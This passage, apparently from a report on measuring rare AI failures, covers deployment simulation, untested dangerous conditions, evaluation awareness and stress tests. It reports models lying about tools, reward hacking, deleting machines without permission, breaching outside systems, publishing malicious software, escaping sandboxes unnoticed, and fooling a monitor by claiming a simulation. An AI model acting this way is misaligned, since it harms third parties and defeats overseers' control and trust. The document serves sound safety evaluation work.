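Wang's severity scale measures something quite different from a toxicity score. Of the errors that people classified, 71% of the mildest were facts the model had recalled wrongly and none were inventions, while 39% of the most severe were inventions. Detoxify's score is closer to a measure of the program's confidence that a text is toxic. It gave a football fan's angry complaint and a violent threat in a story almost the same score, both above 0.995. Two models could differ greatly in how often they write real threats without differing in such scores.

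Both scales also have a ceiling, which limits what either study can show about extremes. Zhou's conversion removes the ceiling mathematically but can't recover differences in severity that the program never measured. Wang's scale has only eight levels above zero, and merging them into fewer levels almost destroyed the ranking of models by slope. We can therefore learn little from the slopes about errors much worse than an invented court case.

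The studies also require different amounts of evidence. Only 5 of Wang's 21 slopes come from at least 500 errors, the minimum in Zhou's third check. The slopes also depend heavily on the cut-off. With the automatic cut-offs, larger models tended to have heavier tails (a correlation of −0.56 between size and slope), but with a cut-off of 0.5 for every model, the correlation was +0.79. With a cut-off of 3 for every model, the number of clearly different pairs fell from 31 to 2.

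Models with similar averages probably often differ in how many severe errors they make, by a factor of about two in the better-measured cases. There is much less evidence about whether the shapes of their tails differ, and estimating a shape takes far more data than counting severe errors.

### What to report besides the mean

A test report should therefore give the number of failures at each level of severity, along with the total number of answers. Readers can then decide how much worse one level is than another. Some evaluations already separate frequency from severity. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of medical advice based on real consultations between doctors, measures how often an AI system's recommendations could cause harm and how severe that harm would be.

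*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) does the same for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as managing a database. It also keeps safety out of its overall reliability score, because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. But its separate safety score is still an average: 1 minus the frequency of violations times their average severity. A low-severity violation is weighted 0.25 and a high-severity one 1, so an agent with low-severity violations in 4% of tasks gets the same safety score, 0.99, as one with high-severity violations in 1%. Frequency and average severity do distinguish these agents when reported separately.

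Upper quantiles and the mean of the worst 1% are useful additions if the test is large enough. The worst 1% of 1,000 answers is only ten answers, so one unusual failure can determine their mean. A report should therefore give the number of answers behind each tail figure and, where possible, a confidence interval. If the tester sampled each query repeatedly, the report should also include the highest failure rates for individual queries, corrected because the highest observed rates are likely to be partly due to luck.

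When no failures are observed at a severity level, the results should include an upper bound as well as the zero. Wang's table of expected errors per million queries lists 0 at the highest severity for 11 of the 21 models. Each model gave only about 4,000 answers, so by the rule of three, the true number could be as high as 750 per million.

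## Predicting misbehaviour rates by replaying real traffic

Most of the tests described so far use prompts that researchers wrote or selected. To estimate how often a new model will misbehave in use, a developer needs prompts that represent real use. OpenAI takes conversations people had with its current model, has the new model write the next reply, and counts the bad replies. Williams and colleagues call this method deployment simulation. They compared its forecasts with what happened after release, which few studies of AI testing have been able to do.

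### How a replay works

The researchers pick a user's message at random from recent traffic, keep the conversation up to that point and delete the rest. If someone has sent GPT-5.2 six messages about a tax form, the new model, GPT-5.4, receives those messages and GPT-5.2's first five replies, then writes the sixth reply itself. Because the context is real, the new model has few clues that it is in a test.

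An automated audit searches the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers add any important ones to their list. They then finalise the grading instructions for each category and use the share of replies that fail as the forecast. After release, they run the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

The method replays only one reply per conversation, so it leaves out how users respond to the new model and what the model does next. In early trials, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

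The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the results mainly apply to ordinary chat.

The study covered 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven involve harmful content or responses, such as harassment and help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 graded both the simulated and the real replies. If it misses a type of failure in both, the forecast can match the measured rate even though both are too low.

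The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. They improved the simulation after release and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before they first looked at the outcomes. A developer could not have used these final forecasts to decide whether to release the model.

### Which failures become more common

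OpenAI's usual safety reports rely on "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that caused earlier models to misbehave. If a new model fails on more of them than the last one did, it might also fail more often in use. These prompts cover nine of the 20 categories for each of the three new releases, which allows 27 comparisons.

In 13 of the 27, the real failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%), which is close to chance. For example, help with violent wrongdoing fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The simulation also showed a fall, but the failure rate on the challenging prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%.

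Extremist content accounts for half of the challenging prompts' six misses. None of the four models produced any in response to those prompts, so the test showed no change at any of the three releases, although the real rate changed by factors of 2.5 to 18. Without this category, the simulation would score 9 out of 10 and the challenging prompts 7 out of 10.

The simulation's correct predictions on extremism were also partly luck. If each simulation had about 200,000 replies, each extremism rate corresponds to only one to three bad replies. The real rate rose about 18-fold with GPT-5.1, but the simulated rate less than doubled. Neither the simulation nor the challenging prompts were much use for the 14 smaller changes, where the simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times.

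A few odd cases can also make the result from a small set of selected prompts misleading. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, shows that the score for avoiding hateful content fell from 94% to 87%. OpenAI found that requests to translate such content had caused the drop, and its policies allow those translations.

### Predicted and observed rates

Models fail far more often on challenging prompts than in real use, so Williams and colleagues had to convert the first rate into an estimate of the second. For each category, they fitted a line between the logarithms of the two rates, using only three data points, one for each earlier model. They then used the line to predict GPT-5.4's real rate. For help with non-violent wrongdoing, the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the simulation predicted 12.0. The real rate was 11.4.

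The simulation was more accurate than the converted rates in 6 of the 9 categories. Its overall advantage was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). However, the researchers corrected an error in the converted rates after seeing the outcomes, so they do not count this result as a confirmed prediction.

Across all 20 categories and three releases, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports that the median error was a factor of 1.5, so if a failure's true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 per 100,000.

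The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-5.4's observed rates range from 2 to 322 per 100,000, and any method that separates common failures from rare ones will get a high correlation. The published rates give a correlation for GPT-5.4 alone of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue.

Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat this assumption, but overall it did not (p = 0.66). It was better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. The table shows some of its best and worst results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

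| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. But it predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, and they became more common. The scoring rule heavily weights large errors on common failures, and the simulation would have scored best if fabricated facts had been excluded.

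The simulation was closer than the simple assumption that rates stay the same as the previous model's in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. The comparison is a little unfair to the simple assumption, which is by definition wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 for all 11. Developers also don't know before release which categories will change. Still, they most need to know about large changes, and they can't predict them from the previous model's rates.

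### Calculator hacking

The largest prediction error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched for information. This is a form of reward hacking, where a model learns to earn credit in training in a way its developers did not intend.

The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. A developer relying on the forecast would have expected the rate to fall by about 85% from GPT-5.2's 11.0, but it roughly tripled.

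The simulation worked better for discovering this behaviour than for predicting its rate. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an audit of that model's simulated replies would have found it before release. Calculator hacking was the only important new kind of misalignment that the researchers knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. They consider the audit's result limited evidence, because they ran the audit in retrospect and the behaviour was fairly common. One success is little evidence that the audit would find a rarer or subtler problem.

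### Where the errors come from

A forecast can be wrong because the test environment differs from the real one, or because people's conversations have changed since the sample was taken. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own traffic. The model and the conversations were then the same as in real use, so any difference in failure rates, apart from chance, had to come from the environment. To measure the effect of changed conversations, they compared GPT-5.4's replies to its own traffic with its replies to GPT-5.2's traffic.

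The two errors multiply, so they can also cancel. If the environment makes failures half as common and the older conversations make them twice as common, the forecast will be right by luck.

The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main problem was using different software from ChatGPT's to generate the replies. They have since fixed this.

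If the environment distorts the old and new models' rates by the same proportion, a developer can correct for it. The simulation gave GPT-5.2 a harassment rate of 37.6, but its real rate was 56.0. Scaling up GPT-5.4's forecast of 36.5 to match gives 54, much closer to the observed 63.4. But the correction is unreliable. In the nine categories with challenging prompts, it improves four of GPT-5.4's forecasts and makes four worse.

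Changes in traffic mattered less, but failure rates still varied while a model stayed the same. In the typical category, they varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. Williams and colleagues therefore suggest sampling only the most recent conversations. They are less sure what caused the variation within a deployment, because OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during these periods. They also warn that these releases were fairly similar, so the results do not show that the method would work for a model with major new abilities.

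### Simulating the tools

The environment is hardest to reproduce for agents. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands that read or change files, and each result affects what it does next. Letting an unreleased model run those commands on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues instead had another model make up the results of the commands. To make them realistic, they gave the model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past commands and results, and read-only access to network services. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees.

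A judge model then saw the real and simulated endings of a session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulation lacked the extra information, and 49.5% of the time when the simulation had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Simulated sessions can look realistic and still give the wrong failure rate, so the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own coding sessions. Its simulated rates of misbehaviour were roughly within the margin of error of the real ones. This is encouraging, but it is an easy case because the same model will often issue commands similar to the original ones. The original session helps less when a new model takes a different approach, which is also when new kinds of failure are likely to appear.

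### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers cannot see OpenAI's private traffic, so Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection. Predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. They were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would have the lower failure rate, compared with 50% for guessing.

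These results are surprisingly good given that the conversations date from 2023 and 2024, about two-thirds of the sample have no more than two user messages, and 3% are just a greeting. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) also reports that the WildChat replays revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to the real one. But errors were far larger for the six categories most closely related to agents' work, such as lying about tools.

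Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader increased the average error for misalignment from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect probably depends on the category, since Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding the reasoning roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, where the grader has to know what the model believed.

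They also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that creates artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour, such as deception or resisting oversight. The WildChat and Petri rankings of these 11 models were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97.

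The WildChat and Petri results may agree because ordinary conversations reveal a general tendency that also determines how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Or they may agree because common, mild failures largely determine Petri's overall score, so both tests measure much the same thing. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. Comparing the WildChat ranking with only the severe failures in Petri would help settle this. Until someone does that, the agreement is weak evidence that average results predict rare, serious failures.

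### Forecasts in later safety reports

OpenAI has published forecasts of this kind with several models, but it is hard to tell how accurate they were. In its April 2026 report on GPT-5.5, OpenAI predicted that about 56 in 100,000 replies would violate the harassment policy. It called the method experimental and warned of "sometimes significant biases". OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, says the simulation had changed too much for a fair check of the GPT-5.5 forecasts to be feasible.

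The July report predicts 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, and finds no significant change from GPT-5.5. The earlier forecast for GPT-5.5 was more than six times as high, so most of the difference probably comes from changes in how OpenAI measured the rate. If developers want others to be able to check their forecasts, they need to keep the old measurement running until they have the results.

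OpenAI checked the environment by having GPT-5.5 replay its own traffic. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment. These figures exclude errors from changes in traffic, which a real forecast would also have.

The report predicts that GPT-5.6 Sol will produce about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5, but 40% more sexual content (0.07% of replies, up from 0.05%) and roughly 40% fewer bad responses about mental health. The statistical test behind the last two predictions can flag up to one in ten unchanged categories by chance, and OpenAI did not correct for testing many categories, so one of the two changes could easily be due to chance.

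One forecast seems to have come true. Simulated coding sessions suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that users would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when its employees used the model. In one case, the model could not find three virtual machines that a user had authorised it to delete. It chose three others without asking, stopped programs running on them and removed working copies of code, so some unsaved work may have been lost. However, some of the replayed sessions came from employees' use of an early version of the same model, so the result was only partly a forecast.

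OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports the opposite change. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A sample of that size is useful for comparing failures that both models show. But by the rule of three, a kind of failure that never appeared in the sample could still occur as often as once in 18,000 tasks.

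### Failures rarer than the sample

Averages from real use usually predict ordinary failure rates to within a factor of two, and they reveal large changes that hard test sets often miss. But OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a failure just below that limit could happen about 12,500 times daily. OpenAI therefore still uses hard prompts and deliberate attacks to look for rare, severe failures.

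Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling as a way to measure rarer failures. The tester sorts conversations into groups by apparent risk, replays far more of the risky ones than a random sample would contain, and then corrects for the imbalance. It is similar to importance sampling, but the tester changes the mix of conversations instead of altering the model. If group i makes up a share Wᵢ of real traffic, and kᵢ of its nᵢ replayed replies are failures, the estimated overall rate is

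W₁ × k₁/n₁ + W₂ × k₂/n₂ + …

Suppose a failure occurs once in a million conversations, and a classifier can pick out a risky 1% of traffic that contains 90% of the failures. A random sample of a million conversations would contain one failure on average. If the tester instead replays 500,000 conversations from the risky group and 500,000 from the rest, the risky group will produce about 45 failures. The estimated rate of failures from the risky group is 0.01 × 45/500,000, or 0.9 per million conversations across all traffic, with a standard error of about 15%.

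The 500,000 replays from the other 99% of traffic will probably produce no failures. By the rule of three, the failure rate there could still be as high as 6 in a million, several times the rate the tester has just measured. Stratified sampling gives a much better estimate of failures where the classifier expects them, but it does not lower the upper limit on failures elsewhere.

In this example, the tester also has to screen 50 million conversations to find 500,000 risky ones, so the classifier must use little compute. OpenAI's LASER method combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find conversations worth evaluating, and a similar method might work here.

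Random and stratified sampling both miss a failure if the old conversations do not contain the situation that causes it. For example, if a new model can use a tool that its predecessor lacked, few people will have asked the predecessor to do anything that requires it. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) accepts that some failures will appear only after release and proposes having reasoning models look for signs of them in users' responses. This can reveal failures sooner, but only after they have affected someone.

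## Dangerous conditions that tests do not reproduce

Some failures happen only under a particular condition, such as a task that turns out to be impossible, or an unexpected connection to the live internet. If c is the chance that the condition arises in a given task, and f is the chance that the model fails when it does, the condition adds

c × f

to the model's failure rate in use. A test that never includes the condition can't measure f. The model will give the same test answers whether f is 0, one in a million or 1, so two models with identical test results can differ in f by any factor at all.

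Running more tests that lack the dangerous condition doesn't help. Suppose the condition arises in 1 in 100,000 real tasks, and a model passes 30 million tests that all lack it. By the rule of three, we can say with 95% confidence that the model fails on at most 1 in 10 million tasks without the condition. Its overall failure rate could still be about 1 in 100,000, because it might fail every time the condition arises (f = 1), and another 30 million such tests would hardly change that. (This is the extreme case of the missing inputs that make extrapolation from the worst test results unreliable.) The problem is much easier if the condition can appear in the tests, even rarely. A sample of 300,000 tasks from real use would have a 95% chance of including it at least once.

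A tester can still infer something about f from ordinary behaviour. For example, a model that never lies about small matters may be less likely to lie about large ones. But this inference depends on a link between the two that the tester can't check without reproducing the condition.

### A condition that Anthropic's audits lacked

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but an outside partner had mistakenly left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed.

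Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. Afterwards, the company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about 1 in 69 million transcripts. But when researchers simulated these conditions 150 times, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of the runs.

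Neither figure could have been calculated from the other, because the first covers many models, mostly on tasks where nothing similar could have happened, while the second estimates f for one model under one staged condition.

Ordinary tests were also little help in choosing between two versions of Mythos 5. Anthropic trained one version partly on exercises that teach a model to respect limits, for example by making a task impossible and rewarding the model only for accepting failure. The version trained without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found this version much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

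The company now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with a broader set of such exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Biased reasoning here means reading evidence selectively to justify an action. The experiment didn't retest the rejected version, so it doesn't show exactly how much that choice worsened the released model's score.

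### Other conditions that tests leave out

New tools and access are the most obvious source of untested conditions. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that agents had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what their task allowed. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that testers had given the agents internet access to match a real attacker's tools. The agents misused it in only a few runs. This misuse could not have occurred in a test without internet access, or in a deployment simulation based on conversations from before the model had that access.

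Users can make a dangerous condition more common without any change in the model. Suppose a trick works 90% of the time, but only one message in a billion contains it. At 2.5 billion messages a day, it succeeds about twice a day. If someone publishes the trick and 1 in 100,000 messages then contains it, it succeeds 22,500 times a day. The developer's estimate of f is still correct, but c has risen 10,000-fold. Williams and colleagues list innocent reasons why use might change, including world events, new applications and new third-party tools.

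Long tasks give a model more time to reach a dangerous situation. If each hour of work carries a 1% chance of a dead end that the model can get past only by doing something forbidden, a one-hour test will reach one 1% of the time and a 34-hour run 29% of the time. The runs in Anthropic's September assessment lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Some situations arise only after many earlier steps. Mythos 5 had to get an email address and register an account before it could publish anything, so a test that stopped after the first few steps would have shown only the preparations. Anthropic is adapting its audits to include impossible tasks, several agents working together and runs of thousands of turns.

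UK AISI also describes a model that was given an impossible task, a cybersecurity test that a configuration error had made unsolvable. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into the institute's testing infrastructure. This set off a security alert but did no damage. Both organisations came across the effects of impossible tasks by accident, which suggests that testers had not been looking for them.

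### Live websites

A staged opportunity may also lack something that a real one has. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes incidents on real websites and systems, some belonging to US federal, state and local agencies. In some cases, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server or submitted a sensitive form it should not have. In others, it got around restrictions on data or on its own browsing tool. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact and were much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents.

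These cases matter because the tasks were ordinary. According to a Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), the main examples come from tasks such as searching the web, filling in forms and collecting data. In most of them, Claude could not finish the task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but acknowledges that people give models ambiguous tasks every day. Therefore, c may be quite high for this condition.

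Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it has checked its security and monitoring. This precaution is sensible, but it removes the condition under which many of the failures appeared. A developer can simulate the internet instead, but the model may detect the simulation.

### When every copy fails together

All copies of a model have the same weights, so a condition that makes one copy fail will often make the others fail too. If 10,000 copies each have an average failure rate of 1 in 10,000 per day and fail independently, about one copy fails each day, and the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is about 1 in 9 million. If the failure rate is the same but every failure comes from a single cue that reaches all the copies at once, such as a particular news event, then all 10,000 copies fail on the same day about once every 27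 years on average, and none fail in between.

A long trial is very unlikely to reveal the second pattern. Running all 10,000 copies for 90 days gives 900,000 copy-days but only 90 independent tests, one per day, with less than a 1% chance of including the cue. If no copy fails, applying the rule of three to the copy-days seems to limit the failure rate to 1 in 300,000, but the true average is 30 times higher. The average number of failures is also the wrong measure of harm if 10,000 simultaneous failures do more damage than the same number spread over 27 years.

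In one incident in Anthropic's September assessment, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four separate runs of one test, because the company had the same name as the fictional target and the model could reach it. A different fictional name might have prevented all four failures, so they are much weaker evidence of general recklessness than four failures with unrelated causes would be.

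A safeguard can fail for the same reason as the model it monitors. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, based on Claude Opus 4.8, on the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5 kept writing that its environment was simulated and the monitor treated this as true. It flagged about half when the written reasoning was removed. Newer monitors, which Anthropic had built to detect and block this kind of behaviour as it happens, caught it reliably.

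Developers therefore can't multiply the model's failure rate by the monitor's. If a model misbehaves in 1 in 10,000 tasks and a monitor misses 1% of misbehaviour in tests, there would be one unnoticed failure in a million tasks, provided the two failed independently. But if the same false belief misleads both, the rate of unnoticed failures could be close to 1 in 10,000.

### How often models recognise a test

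Sometimes the missing condition is that the model doesn't think it is in a test. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in three ways, using conversations and tasks completed by GPT-5.2. First, they gave each full transcript to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether it came from a test or from real use. Second, a monitor checked the model's written reasoning for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test. Third, another monitor looked for "metagaming", a broader category that includes any reasoning about how others are overseeing or grading the model.

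The tests included two groups of alignment tests, one on scheming and one on reward hacking, and capability tests in coding, mathematics and question answering.

| Measure | Real traffic | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy labels the transcript a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% | 98.9–100% |
| Written reasoning about being in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.20–26.80% | None detected |
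| Metagaming | 0.12% | 61.87–76.03% | At least 0.84% |

Explicit reasoning about being tested was 67 to 1,489 times as common in alignment tests as in real use. Rates in simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use on all three measures.

The separate copy mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests were largely ones in which people were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. Changing a test's format may therefore help make it less recognisable, although Williams and colleagues warn that even small differences from real use can reveal a test.

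Suppose a model behaved one way when this detector classified a transcript as a test, and another way otherwise. Even at the lowest detection rate, 98.9%, only 11 of 1,000 test transcripts would show the second behaviour. If the model passed all 11, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate in transcripts not classified as tests would be about 24%, rather than the 0.3% calculated from 1,000 passes. With a detection rate of 100%, the tests would provide no bound.

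This calculation is pessimistic because the detector saw the whole transcript and the researchers asked it directly whether it was looking at a test. A model in the middle of a task has seen only part of the transcript and may never consider the question. The second measure is closer to what models notice unprompted, but it misses anything they don't write down. All these figures also come from one model.

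Newer models may think about testing even more often. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on UK AISI's findings, reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The test and the measure both differ from OpenAI's, so the two sets of figures don't establish a trend.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour as a result. To find out whether recognition matters, researchers have to change what the model believes about its situation while keeping the task the same. Anthropic did this by restarting the incident transcripts at chosen points and editing the evidence the model saw.

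Clearer signs that the internet was real changed Mythos 5's behaviour surprisingly little. It more often acknowledged that its actions might do harm, but it mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, which had already accepted that its target was a real company, attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had approved the attack.

Other evidence suggests that observation changes what models do. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. OpenAI found that agents write noticeably less reasoning after learning that a monitor is watching, according to 凤凰网科技. In the study by Williams and colleagues, graders judged that thoughts about testing had affected the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployments. These judgements rely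 on the model's written reasoning, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment that directly changes the model's belief about whether it is being tested.

The results of Anthropic's staged cybersecurity exercise seem too pessimistic, whereas the usual worry is that a model will behave better when it recognises a test and make the results too optimistic. In 76% of the runs where Mythos 5 did severe harm, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but decided that the people or companies it met were bots or actors. The newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only in runs where they had called the environment a simulation.

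It is unclear how much the model's belief that it was in a simulation caused its behaviour. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the original incident piece by piece, the copies were much more likely to conclude that it came from a real system. This suggests that the model in the incident adopted the belief partly because it justified finishing the task. If so, making a test more realistic may not be enough to convince a model that its surroundings are real, and a model could reach the same conclusion in real use. Anthropic also notes that much of its models' training takes place in simulations, which may incline them to assume they are in one when unsure.

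A tester who knows only that a model recognised the test can't tell whether the model will fail more or less often in use than in the test.

### Written reasoning is becoming less informative

Most measures of evaluation awareness depend on the reasoning a model writes before it acts. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns that several properties that make this reasoning useful are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

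Newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without visible working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a particular subject out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. UK AISI tested this only by explicitly instructing the models to do it, so the results don't show how often they do it on their own.

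If a future model rarely writes about being tested, a tester won't know whether the model no longer detects tests or detects them without writing about them. Monitoring after release also becomes less reliable, and developers depend on it to catch failures under conditions that no test included.

In another experiment, UK AISI asked models to escape a weak simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. A monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. A version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide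 or requires long reasoning.

### What stress tests add

When ordinary tests lack a dangerous condition, testers can run a stress test, which puts the model in a staged version of the dangerous situation and measures f directly. Anthropic describes such case studies as a way to turn abstract threats into concrete examples, such as an agent that alters records or hides a code change, so that developers can measure similar failures.

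After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic built one stress test around an unsolvable hacking exercise and another around coding tasks that a model can't complete without testing or breaking the limits of its sandbox. The table shows the share of runs in which each model misbehaved.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in a coding task |
|---|---|---|
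| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |

Mythos 5 does badly on both tests, but the other models rank very differently on the two. Mythos 5.1 is the best of the eight in the coding tasks and the third worst in the hacking exercise. Across all eight models, the rank correlation between the two columns is zero. Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation in either direction, and Anthropic warns against relying on the exact order. Still, a model's f for one condition poorly predicted its f for the other, even though the conditions are quite similar and both involve tasks with no permitted solution.

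A stress test without failures is more convincing if some model is known to fail it. A third scenario was a simplified copy of an attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out on the AI company Hugging Face. None of Anthropic's eight production models attacked in this scenario, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat on its tasks attacked in 38% of runs. The scenario can therefore provoke the behaviour, at least in a model inclined to it. Judging by the margin of error on the 38%, that model was probably run about 50 times. If each of the other models was run as often, the 95% upper bound on its attack rate in this scenario is about 6%, which is much too high to show that such attacks are rare enough to ignore.

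The staging can make these rates too high or too low. In the hacking exercise, an automated auditor tried to provoke misbehaviour, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment. A language model wrote the messages from supposed humans, and they sometimes read that way, so a model that called the exercise a simulation was right and may have had good reason to think so. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the measured rates would be too low.

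Stress tests also don't measure c, the frequency of the dangerous conditions in use. Opus 5 did severe harm in 31% of stress-test runs, but Anthropic doesn't know how often the necessary conditions, such as an impossible task with unclear authorisation, occur in use. If they occur in 1 in 1,000 tasks, and the 31% carries over, there would be 31,000 severe failures per 100 million tasks. If they occur in 1 in 10 million, there would be about 3. Running the stress test more often would make the 31% more precise but would not narrow this 10,000-fold range.

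Developers can sometimes estimate c separately by searching past transcripts for the condition instead of the failure. Anthropic's large search began by looking for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. Many were probably false alarms, since an address can appear in a transcript without any internet connection. An earlier, narrower search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, including the one that contained the fourth incident.

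## When correlated traits stay correlated at the extremes

Testers who use a model's ordinary behaviour to predict how it will behave in dangerous situations rely on a correlation between the two. But researchers measure correlations mostly on typical cases, and they can be much weaker or stronger among extreme ones.

### Why the best on one trait are seldom the best on another

In *Why the tails come apart* (2014), Gregory Lewis, writing as Thrasymachus, observed that people who are extreme on one trait are rarely as extreme on a correlated one. The tennis players with the fastest recorded serves are very good, but they aren't the best players of their time. Many thousands of American men are taller than the average NBA player but don't play in the NBA.

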